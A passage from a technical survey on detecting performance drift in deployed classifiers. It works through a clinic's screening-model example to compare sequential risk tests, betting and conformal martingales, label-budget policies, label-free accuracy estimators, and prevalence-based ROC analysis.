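4. Sound the alarm as soon as *L* > *U* + ε.

If the risk never rises by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Giving each bound a 2.5% chance of error therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. This protection makes the test somewhat slower to raise an alarm. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, ε was 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 labelled cases from before launch, *U* was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The measured error rate therefore had to rise by about 7.5 points, plus the uncertainty in the new data, to set off the alarm. A fixed minimum such as the clinic's 0.70 would remove the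 uncertainty in *U*, and they note that the test is easy to adapt to one.

They tried the test on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Clean images set off no alarm. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to people. This held for five separately trained networks. In a second experiment, a classifier for small colour photographs gave a set of possible answers for each image, and the loss was 1 if the set left out the right one. Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently set off the alarm.

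The main difficulty for the clinic is that, if conditions keep changing, *L* is a bound on the running risk, which is the average over the whole period since launch. Suppose precision stays at 0.82 for a year and then drops to 0.65. With the same number of flagged patients every month, the running average would take another 29 months to fall below 0.70. By then the classifier would have violated the three-month requirement for more than two years.

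One solution is to start a new test every month and sound the alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time before the first one. If each test has a 5% error risk, that minimum is 20 months. For an average of at least ten years, the clinic would have to lower each test's risk to 1 in 120. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another way to turn such tests into change detectors, and shows that the expected detection delay gets shorter as the harm gets larger.

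### Betting against the classifier

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running average. Their method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the classifier is violating its requirement. For the clinic, the gambler bets that more than 30% of flagged patients don't have the condition. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by

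1 + λ(*z* − 0.30),

where *z* is 1 for a false positive and 0 for a true positive, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.5, each false positive multiplies the wealth by 1.35 and each true positive by 0.85. If precision is exactly 0.70, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality states that a gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The clinic can therefore sound the alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however often it looks.

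If precision drops to 0.60 on the day the betting starts, the wealth reaches 20 after about 140 flagged patients on average. If it drops only to 0.65, a stake of 0.5 is too large and the wealth typically doesn't grow. With a stake of 0.24, the alarm would come after about 530 patients. The gambler doesn't know the size of the drop, so Timans and colleagues recalculate the stake from the results so far.

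A long period of good performance also delays detection. With a fixed stake of 0.5 and a precision of 0.82, the first 500 flagged patients would reduce the gambler's wealth to almost nothing. If precision then fell to 0.60, the wealth would take about 1,900 more patients to reach 20. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by betting nothing while the record is better than the limit, and by calculating the stake from recent cases only. Using fewer cases lets the stake adjust faster but makes it more sensitive to chance.

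The experiments compared the betting method with watching whether the measured average crossed the limit. On satellite images from five years after the training data, watching the average wrongly ruled out some classifier settings that were still acceptable. The betting method had the shortest delays of the methods that kept false alarms under control.

### Conformal martingales

The gambler can also bet that something has changed, without specifying a minimum performance. A conformal test martingale ranks the classifier's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A gambler who bets on large errors will make a lot of money if they become too frequent.

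Such a test can react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, for example, WATCH compares new patients mainly with earlier young adults. A second martingale, which tracks only the inputs, determines when the reweighting starts and helps explain alarms. The likely cause is a covariate shift too large for the reweighting to handle if both martingales react, and concept shift if only the main one does.

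In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The change made the model's prediction intervals slightly more reliable, but an ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. When they introduced harmful concept shifts into three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average, and the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas after 537 to 803. The models in these tests predicted quantities, not classes. Prinster and colleagues later found that their general theorem needed an extra condition, which their experimental setting satisfies.

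WATCH is faster partly because detecting that errors have become unusual is easier than testing whether their average has passed a limit, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. In their simulations, ordinary conformal martingales behaved much the same under slow harmful drift as under slow harmless drift, and consistently detected only sharp changes. A martingale can also lose its accumulated evidence once the changed data become the new normal. WATCH would give the clinic a useful early alert, but neither an alarm nor the absence of one would establish whether precision was below 0.70.

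A monitor can miss the clinic's problem entirely if it tracks the wrong quantity. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monthly monitor for credit models that deliberately ignores the overall number of defaults and tests only how well the scores separate risky loans from safe ones. This makes sense for a lender who expects defaults to rise and fall with the economy. A similar monitor at the clinic would ignore the fall in prevalence that pushes precision below its minimum.

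The false-alarm guarantee of a conformal martingale also assumes that, while nothing is wrong, the order of the cases carries no information. Real data often violate this assumption because one week tends to resemble the next. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used such a monitor to control updates to forecasting models on five real data streams, and it kept raising alarms. They traced the failure to the streams rather than to the monitor's design. They recommend checking how often a monitor fires when nothing is wrong before relying on its guarantee, which seems sensible for a clinic that sees seasonal diseases.

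### Spending a small label budget

The clinic examines every flagged patient anyway, so it can measure precision at no extra cost, whereas many other operators have to pay an expert for every label. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the cases the classifier misses. At launch, the classifier passes 780 of every 1,000 patients, and only 20 of those have the condition, so examining 100 passed patients at random would turn up two or three missed cases.

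*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) presents MLDemon, a system for such operators that decides when to request labels. The system addresses two problems. In the estimation problem, the aim is to know the classifier's current accuracy, and the penalty is the average size of the error. In the decision problem, the aim is only to know whether accuracy is above or below a threshold. One version of the penalty counts each wrong decision equally. Another weights it by how far accuracy is from the threshold, so passing a classifier with an accuracy of 0.89 when the threshold is 0.90 adds little to the penalty.

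In each case, an anomaly detector scores how unusual the recent inputs look. MLDemon ranks that score among all earlier ones and collects labels more often when it is high. It always continues to collect some labels, because accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs. In the decision problem, it also uses the latest accuracy estimate. If the estimate is far above the threshold, a moderate error in it won't change the decision, so MLDemon can leave a longer gap before the next label.

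Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with two simpler policies on eight data streams, including spam, typing patterns, Australian weather and faces with and without masks. One policy collected labels on a fixed schedule, and the other, Request-and-Reverify, collected them only when the anomaly score crossed a set level. Across the eight streams and three penalties, MLDemon had the best trade-off between errors and labels in 19 of 24 comparisons, and was at most about a fifth worse than the best policy in the other five. With few labels, its average error in estimating accuracy was about 20% lower than Request-and-Reverify's.

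The theoretical analysis assumes that the data change by no more than a fixed amount from one case to the next, because no policy can guarantee anything if accuracy may collapse at any moment. Under the worst drift this assumption allows, neither MLDemon nor any other policy does better than the fixed schedule, apart from minor factors, and Request-and-Reverify has no useful guarantee. In this worst case, halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels. MLDemon does better than the fixed schedule in average conditions, especially in the decision problem, where it can save labels while accuracy is far from the threshold.

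In the experiments, MLDemon computed each estimate from the latest 15 labels. At an accuracy of 0.90, an estimate from 15 labels has a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, so MLDemon is better suited to deciding when to look closely than to proving a violation. Ginart and colleagues also assume that experts provide correct labels almost immediately.

Another way to get more from a limited number of expert labels is to have a second model label the remaining cases and use the expert's labels to correct its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, the method estimates the risk from 15 cases labelled by the model, then adds the average difference between true and model labels on the cases labelled by the expert, who labelled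 one per step. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, though a poor model helps little. On images with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the version with expert labels alone at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised it. The gain of about 40 steps is modest, and these runs allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, which most operators would find too high. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with similar monitors for weekly batches. Their guarantee is approximate and requires a reasonable number of expert labels in every batch.

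### What label delay costs

Late labels needn't make any of these tests invalid. If every label takes two months, the clinic gets the same evidence in the same order, and the false-alarm risk stays at 5%. But the alarm comes two months later, on top of the time it takes to collect enough evidence:

time from violation to alarm = time to screen enough patients + label delay.

Suppose precision drops to 0.60 on 1 June because prevalence has fallen. The clinic now flags about 115 patients a month, so it takes about five weeks to flag the 140 that the betting test needs. With the two-month delay, the alarm comes in early September. If precision drops only to 0.65, the test needs about 530 patients, which takes four months of screening, and the alarm comes in early December. Both dates are optimistic because they assume a well-chosen stake and no losses from the good months before June. Screening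 more patients would shorten the time needed to reach these numbers but not the two-month delay. For mental-health outcomes, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* gives a year as the most realistic delay. With a delay that long, even a perfect test would mainly describe past performance.

Prati and de Faria point out that if the delay in getting labels is unrelated to the classifier and the label, the estimate only lags, but otherwise it is biased. For example, the clinic might be able to confirm the condition within two weeks but need eight weeks and a second scan to rule it out. Among patients flagged in the past 12 weeks, it would then have results for ten-twelfths of the true positives but only four-twelfths of the false positives. If true precision were 0.70, those results would give 0.85, and a test that used them would give high confidence in a wrong answer. The clinic can correct this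 by leaving out everyone flagged in the past eight weeks, including those whose results are already in. The resulting estimate is unbiased but at least eight weeks old. Waiting can't correct the bias from labels that never arrive because of the classifier's own decisions, such as labels for patients it doesn't flag.

The clinic can offset a known delay by testing against a higher internal threshold. If precision can fall by at most one point a month and labels are two months old, a measured precision of 0.72 means that the current value could already be 0.70. If collecting enough evidence takes another four months, the internal threshold would rise to 0.76. The higher threshold gives the clinic time to act, but more alarms will not be followed by a violation. If falling prevalence lowered precision by more than the assumed one point a month, the alarm would again come too late.

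## Estimating performance when no labels arrive

Unlabelled data alone cannot reveal a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier has processed a batch of new cases, and consider two worlds with exactly the same inputs:

- In world A, the correct label of every case is the one the classifier gave, so accuracy is 100%.
- In world B, the correct label of every case is the other one, so accuracy is 0%.

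Any estimate based only on the inputs and the classifier's outputs is the same in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. In a milder and more realistic version, the clinic flags 150 of 1,000 patients, and either 120 or 90 of those flagged have the condition. Precision would be 0.80 or 0.60, but the patient records would be the same in both cases, so collecting more unlabelled records wouldn't help.

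*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states formally that, without further assumptions, one can determine accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together allow just one possible P(Y | X) for the new data. Covariate shift meets this condition wherever the old data cover the new inputs, because P(Y | X) stays the same. Label shift can also meet it, because one can then estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs, but concept shift doesn't. Every method that works without labels therefore assumes that something has stayed the same, which the unlabelled data can't fully confirm.

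### Averaging the classifier's confidence

The average confidence of a calibrated classifier is its expected accuracy. With confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.60 on four cases, the expected accuracy is 3.25 / 4, or 0.81. To estimate precision, the clinic would instead average the predicted probability of the condition among flagged patients.

The scores have to be calibrated on the new data, and good calibration at launch doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the screening classifier gives every flagged patient the same probability, 0.82, which matches its precision at launch. If prevalence falls to 11.5%, flagged patients still get 0.82, so the estimate doesn't change, while true precision drops to 0.70. If the scores were more finely graded, the estimate would fall a little, but less than true precision.

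The clinic could get the right answer from the same patients by assuming label shift. If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and prevalence is π, the share of patients flagged is

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.85π.

At launch the clinic flags 22% of patients. If it now flags 14.8%, prevalence must be (0.148 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 11.5%, which puts precision at 0.70. With 1,000 patients a month, this estimate of precision has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Estimating precision from labels for the month's 148 flagged patients would give a standard error of 3.8 points, and the clinic would have to wait for the labels. Lipton and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate prevalence for classifiers with many classes.

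This estimate is reliable only if its assumption holds. If specificity had slipped to 0.94, a flagged share of 14.8% would mean a precision of 0.64. The clinic would also flag 14.8% if prevalence had stayed at 20% and sensitivity had dropped to 0.54. Precision would then be 0.73, which meets the requirement, but the classifier would miss nearly half of the patients with the condition.

### Average thresholded confidence

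Garg and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need calibrated scores. In average thresholded confidence, the user takes three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled data held back from training. For the screening classifier at launch, this is 6%.
2. Find the confidence level that 6% of those cases fall below. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. On new data, take the share of cases below 0.70 as the error rate. If it is 9%, the estimated accuracy is 0.91.

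The method only requires that, when conditions change, the share of cases below the threshold still matches the share that the classifier gets wrong. The two groups needn't contain the same cases.

In a test on radar data, they did not. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings made off Yantai, China, over three days of varying seas. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, to tell targets such as ships and buoys from wave echoes, then estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70 recordings. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true error rates on average, in percentage points. Each range of true error rates has equal weight in the averages, so the many easy recordings don't dominate.

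| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Probabilistic optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| The same with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Both confidence methods greatly overestimated the detectors' performance, especially on the recordings where the detectors did worst. The detectors' confidence often stayed high when they were wrong.

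Zang and colleagues proposed the two better methods, which use the proportions of the classes. Suppose a fifth of the training cases were targets and the detector now reports targets in half of all cases. If the true proportion is still a fifth, at least 30% of its answers are wrong, however confident it is. Probabilistic optimal transport pairs the detector's output probabilities with a set of labels in the training proportions, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The average mismatch is the estimated error rate. The thresholded version counts the pairs whose mismatch exceeds a level set on labelled data. Average confidence is the same calculation as probabilistic optimal transport, but with the detector's own answers as the labels. Those answers give the smallest possible mismatch, so average confidence never estimates a higher error rate than the transport method.

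The improvement depends on class proportions staying as they were in training, but prevalence changes at the clinic. Under the transport method, the drop in flagged patients from 22% to 14.8% would count as evidence that the classifier was missing cases.

### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, developed a way to check, without labels from the new data, whether a classifier is still within a margin of its original test result. The filter estimates present accuracy and then tests whether the loss is within the margin:

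1. For each case, compute 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its two highest scores.
2. On a separate set of labelled data, fit a logistic regression that converts these signals into the probability that the classifier's answer is correct.
3. Average this probability over the original test data and over the new data.
4. Test whether the new average is lower than the old one by more than the margin, *m*.

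The last step is a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the classifier has become unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, whereas an ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed. The clinic's contract also places the burden of proof on showing that the classifier is still acceptable. The filter therefore returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and a small sample tends to give "inconclusive".

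Suppose the average probability of a correct answer is 0.940 on 1,000 test cases and 0.925 on 1,000 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both sets. If the margin is 3 percentage points, the lowest acceptable average is 0.910, and the new average is 0.015 above it. The standard error of the difference is 0.15 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.0067, so the new average is 2.2 standard errors above the limit. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.645, so the result is "suitable". With only 200 new cases, the new average would be 1.3 standard errors above the limit, and the result would be "inconclusive".

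The filter can guarantee at most a 5% risk of passing a classifier whose accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, but only if the user knows how far off the estimated accuracies are. If the filter overstates accuracy by δ₁ on the test data and δ₂ on the new data, the user must replace the margin *m* with *m* + δ₁ − δ₂. For example, if the estimate is correct for the test data but 2 points too high for the new data, a margin of 3 points shrinks to 1.

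Measuring δ₂ takes labels from the new data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the owner periodically collect a small labelled sample, and they acknowledge that there is no guarantee unless these errors are known. At the accuracy in this example, even 100 labels would leave a standard error of around 2 points in δ₂, which is most of the margin and not much smaller than the error from measuring accuracy directly with the same labels.

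The experiments used no such correction and set the margin to zero, so a classifier was suitable only if it did at least as well on the new data as on the test data. The table gives the main results at the 5% level. An "inconclusive" answer counts as correct if accuracy had dropped.

| Task | How the new data differ | Correct answers | Unsuitable cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, various regions | 91.9% | 1.8% |
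| Genetic treatments in images of cells | New laboratory batches | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Groups of people mentioned | 93.3% | 0.2% |

Pouget and colleagues call a wrongly passed case a false positive, but for an operator it is a missed violation of the margin, not a false alarm.

In about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments on the satellite images, accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. The filter passed none of these cases. This is a strong result, but the experiments recombined the same 46 groups of images and three trained classifiers, so they contain far fewer than 29,000 independent tests. The filter was also cautious, often returning "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by up to 3 points.

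A margin of zero makes the task easier, because the filter only has to get the direction of the change right. On the satellite images, it often overestimated accuracy on the new data. The overestimate tended to grow as performance got worse, though more slowly than the loss itself. If accuracy fell by 10 points but the filter estimated a loss of only 4, it would reject the classifier with a margin of zero and pass it with a margin of 5 points. In a trial with a 5-point margin, Pouget and colleagues found that this miscalibration led the filter to pass more unsuitable cases.

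The filter covers covariate shift but not label shift, and so far it covers only accuracy. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not protect the clinic from falling precision. When prevalence drops to 11.5%, the screening classifier's accuracy rises from 0.940 to 0.944, so the filter would correctly output "suitable" even as precision reached its required minimum.

### Disagreement between equally good models

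Many models can fit the same training data about equally well, and they mostly agree on familiar cases. If they disagree on new cases, the training data didn't settle which answer is right, so there is less reason to trust the deployed classifier. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor based on this idea. D3M detects a likely drop in performance but doesn't estimate its size.

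D3M works in three stages:

1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer is probabilistic. It describes a range of plausible scores for each case, so software can draw many variants of the classifier without training each one. The deployed classifier uses the average of the variants' predicted probabilities.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of cases held back from training and draw a number of variants. For each variant, count how often its answers differ from the deployed classifier's, and record the highest rate. Repeat this with many batches to learn what rates are normal.
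3. **Deploy.** Calculate the highest disagreement rate on a batch of new cases in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal rates.

With that setting, about 10% of batches will cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. After calibration, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping old patient records with the classifier. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and must train more models during monitoring.

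Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks in which the classifier was known to do worse on the new data: predicting heart disease at other hospitals, classifying a newly collected set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and finding cancer in lymph-node slides from another hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50 cases. The input test trains a separate classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and raises an alarm if that classifier succeeds.

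| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 cases | Photographs, 10 / 50 cases | Lymph-node slides, 10 / 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Input test | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |

D3M was roughly as good as Detectron on the slides and somewhat worse on the other tasks with 50 cases. Its results for heart disease were erratic. The detection rate fell to 25% with 20 patients, and with 50 it had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues say that D3M needs careful tuning, and one of its settings can raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

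They also tested whether D3M would ignore harmless change. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using hospital data from before 2018. It performed about as well in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M and all the rival methods detected the change.

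The guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version of D3M that searches every model with a low enough error rate on the training distribution, and they assume that the rule that determines the correct labels hasn't changed. If none of these models disagrees with the classifier more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rate among these models has risen enough, the method detects the rise with high probability, and it needs fewer cases to detect larger rises. But if the classifier is weak, some models may already disagree with it so often on the old data that the highest rate doesn't rise on the new data, even though other models now disagree with it more. The detection rate then stays near the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

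These guarantees are about disagreement, and the theory links disagreement to errors in only one direction. Nguyen and colleagues show that a real rise in the error rate implies that some equally good model disagrees more with the classifier, as long as the true labelling rule is among the models considered. Their proof of the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can have changed and ε is the error rate on the training distribution. But the inputs on which two fixed models disagree are themselves such a set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ, and the condition can be met only if κ and ε are both zero. The proof therefore doesn't show that a shift D3M is guaranteed to detect has made the classifier less accurate, and only the experiments provide evidence on that question.

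D3M also doesn't use a minimum performance level and counts any rise in the error rate as deterioration. It would probably raise no alarm at the clinic, because the falling prevalence there brings in no unfamiliar kinds of patient and slightly lowers the overall error rate.

### Why an alarm on the inputs is a poor substitute

The simplest method without labels is to monitor the inputs and raise an alarm when they change. The input test in the last table missed nearly all the batches of new photographs, even though the classifier was less accurate on them. Input monitors also flag harmless changes.

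Darabi, Jalali and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (November 2026). They simulated a base station that uses a neural network to estimate how the radio channel distorts a phone's signal. This task is signal estimation rather than classification, and the performance measure is the mean squared error of the estimate.

Phones regularly send the base station pilot signals with known values. The error-based monitor hides a quarter of these pilots from the neural network, which estimates the channel at those points from the rest. The monitor compares this estimate with a noisy measurement from the hidden pilots and subtracts the part of the difference that noise would explain. Darabi and colleagues compared the error-based monitor with one that tracks the network's inputs and one that tracks its activations, the intermediate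 values it computes. They set all three to raise an alarm in 5% of time windows under a baseline condition.

They called a window harmful if the network's error in those conditions was at least 1.5 times its baseline at the same signal-to-noise ratio, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times that baseline.

| What the monitor tracks | Harmful windows flagged | Benign windows flagged | Benign windows flagged, averaging over five |
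|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| Internal activations | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% | 53% |

The input monitor was only slightly more likely to flag a harmful window than a benign one. In one type of channel it flagged 43% of the windows although nothing was wrong, and in another it flagged only 13% although the network's estimates had become much worse. Averaging over five windows raised the error-based monitor's detection rate to 96%, but it made the other two flag many more benign windows. With such monitors, more data give stronger evidence that something has changed but don't show whether the change matters.

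All the results come from simulations, and the error-based monitor has an advantage that most classifiers lack, because the hidden pilots serve as noisy labels. The clinic couldn't create an equivalent by rerunning the classifier on past patients with known diagnoses, because a fixed classifier would give the same answers as before.

A good estimate of error can still lead to bad decisions if that error is the wrong measure of performance. Darabi and colleagues let the base station switch between the neural network and a conventional method, choosing the one with the lower monitored error. Over a schedule of changing channels, the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks with switching, compared with 16% to 17% when the base station always used the conventional method. The network's errors were smaller on average but more often the kind that disrupts decoding.

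Input monitors can also miss changes that harm a classifier. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to COMPAS, a collection of US criminal-justice records. A monitor that checked each input separately missed a subtle change in the recorded ages, even though the classifier's false positive rate had gone up.

### The same shift from two causes

Noise in recorded ages can look like a real ageing of the population in a classifier's inputs, but the two affect performance differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects performance estimates made without labels.

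Their example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening drops sharply, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case customers are as likely to cancel as before. The model receives more low values in both cases.

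Leest and colleagues tested two common estimators on simulated versions of these events. Importance weighting gives more weight to past labelled customers who resemble current ones, and assumes that the population has changed. The other estimator uses optimal transport to match current inputs with past labelled customers, and assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The first column of results gives the error from assuming that the score hasn't changed.

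| What happened | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption was true, but was less accurate than simply assuming no change when it was false. Assuming no change was also more accurate than either estimator when both events happened together. An operator who picks an estimator without knowing the cause of a shift may therefore get a less accurate estimate than last month's figure.

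Leest and colleagues get the missing information from data-system logs rather than from the inputs. These logs can record whether a match between tables failed or how old a value is. Engineers can use them to reproduce the fault in past data with known labels, adjust separately for changes in the population, and calculate how the model performs under both. They can also estimate how much performance repairing each fault would restore. In tests with artificial faults in real datasets, separating faults from population changes generally improved both estimates, but the method only covers faults that show up in the logs.

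The clinic could run the same check before trusting its estimate of prevalence. Suppose the share of flagged patients drops to 14.8% in the month when one laboratory stops sending blood-test results. The clinic can delete that laboratory's results from its launch data and rerun the classifier. If the classifier then flags about 14.8% of the launch patients, the missing results are enough to explain the drop, and the clinic has no reason to conclude that prevalence has fallen to 11.5%.

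## Models that link operating conditions to performance

To get from a prevalence of 11.5% to a precision of 0.70, the clinic uses a very small environment model. Larger ones have the same two halves. One half describes which conditions occur and how often, and the other describes how well the classifier does under each of them. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the expected performance:

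expected accuracy = Σ (frequency of condition *c* × accuracy under condition *c*).

If a car's pedestrian detector is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 80% in rain, its expected accuracy is 92% when it rains 20% of the time and 89% when it rains 40% of the time.

The operator can use the sum to estimate present performance by entering this week's weather frequencies, or to forecast next month's performance by entering the frequencies expected then. Entering hypothetical frequencies shows which weather conditions would make performance fall below the minimum, but not whether those conditions will occur.

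This approach helps operators whose labels arrive slowly, because only one of its two parts needs labels. The part that models the weather uses records that are available immediately. The part that links weather to performance needs labelled cases, but old ones are enough as long as the classifier still performs in rain as it did when they were collected.

The frequencies must be shares of all cases for accuracy, but shares of flagged cases for precision. At launch, a fifth of the clinic's patients are under 50, and precision is 0.49 for them and 0.85 for the rest. Weighting the two precisions by the number of patients gives 0.78, which is wrong because the younger patients make up only 8% of those flagged. Weighting by flagged patients gives the correct 0.82.

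### Prevalence

In the clinic's model the only condition that changes is prevalence, π. True positives make up 0.90π of all patients and false positives make up 0.05(1 − π), so

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)).

Setting precision to 0.70 and multiplying out gives 0.90π = 0.70 × (0.05 + 0.85π). That simplifies to 0.305π = 0.035, so π is 0.115. This is the classifier's breaking point, the smallest change in its environment that pushes it below its requirement. For any classifier and any minimum precision *r*, the breaking point satisfies

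π / (1 − π) = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [false positive rate / true positive rate].

The breaking point depends heavily on specificity. It rises from 11.5% to 13.5% if specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, and falls to 9.4% if specificity is 0.96. If the clinic measured specificity on 800 patients without the condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.935 to 0.965. The breaking point could then be anywhere between 8% and 14%, so a cautious clinic would start to worry at 14%.

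The formula works because a label shift doesn't change the true and false positive rates. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett built a general method on this fact. They had in mind problems such as fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes every month and nobody knows exactly what each kind of error costs. The classifier that performs best on one test set may therefore be a poor choice a few months later.

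Provost and Fawcett plot each classifier as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical one. A classifier with an adjustable threshold traces a curve, called the ROC curve. Prevalence and costs affect neither axis, so they enter only as the slope of a line. Two classifiers have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

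(cost of a false positive × share of negatives) / (cost of a false negative × share of positives).

Suppose negatives outnumber positives five to one. If both errors are equally harmful, the slope is 5, and the best classifier produces few false positives. If a missed positive is 25 times as harmful as a false positive, the slope is 1/5, and the best classifier flags many more cases.

Only classifiers on the convex hull, the upper-left outline of all the points, can be the best choice at some slope, so the owner can discard the others. The owner can also check whether uncertainty about costs affects the choice. With the same five-to-one mix, if a false positive costs \$10 to \$20 and a missed positive \$200 to \$250, the slope is between 1/5 and 1/2. In Provost and Fawcett's example, one classifier is best over this whole range, though its threshold may need adjusting. For slopes from 1/2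 to 3, three different classifiers are each best over part of the range.

The clinic can use the same plot for its minimum precision. To keep precision at 0.70, the true positive rate must be at least 9.3 times the false positive rate when prevalence is 20%, and 21 times when it is 10%. The screening classifier's ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so the clinic would have to raise the threshold at a prevalence of 10%. If a higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the ratio would be about 27. The classifier would then meet the precision requirement down to a prevalence of about 8%, but it would miss twice as many patients who have the condition.

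### The prevalence formula in real use

Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) compared a prediction based on prevalence with the results after launch in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*. Their service searches satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel below the sea surface but leave visible bands on it. Experts check the images the classifier flags, so false positives waste their time.

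Developers had trained and tested the service's earlier classifier on equal numbers of images with and without waves, although only about one in twenty archive images shows a wave. Its precision was 0.794 on balanced data but 0.192 on the images that experts had checked. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased precision to 0.464 but reduced sensitivity from 0.963 to 0.818.

Pinelo and colleagues then developed a better classifier and tested it at a prevalence of 5%, with a threshold fixed in advance. It found 82.7% of the waves and flagged 0.34% of the other images. These rates give a precision of 0.996 on balanced data and 0.927 at a prevalence of 5%, so the difference comes from prevalence alone. They committed to publishing the precision in real use, whatever the result.

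Between 22 July and 28 August 2026, precision was 0.794 and sensitivity 0.669. The mix of images can't explain the shortfall, because waves appeared in 19% of the images that experts checked in this period, and the formula predicts a precision of 0.98 at that prevalence. The half of the model that describes performance had become inaccurate, because the classifier was worse at telling waves from other patterns in the live images. In an earlier check, on images that experts had verified within about ten days of the dataset's closing date, the false positive rate was already 1.0%, three times the expected figure.

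The experts did not check a random sample, so the 0.794 may not hold for the whole archive. Even so, the new classifier was far more precise than the old one. The formula correctly predicted that precision would be lower than on balanced data but greatly underestimated the drop.

### Operational profiles

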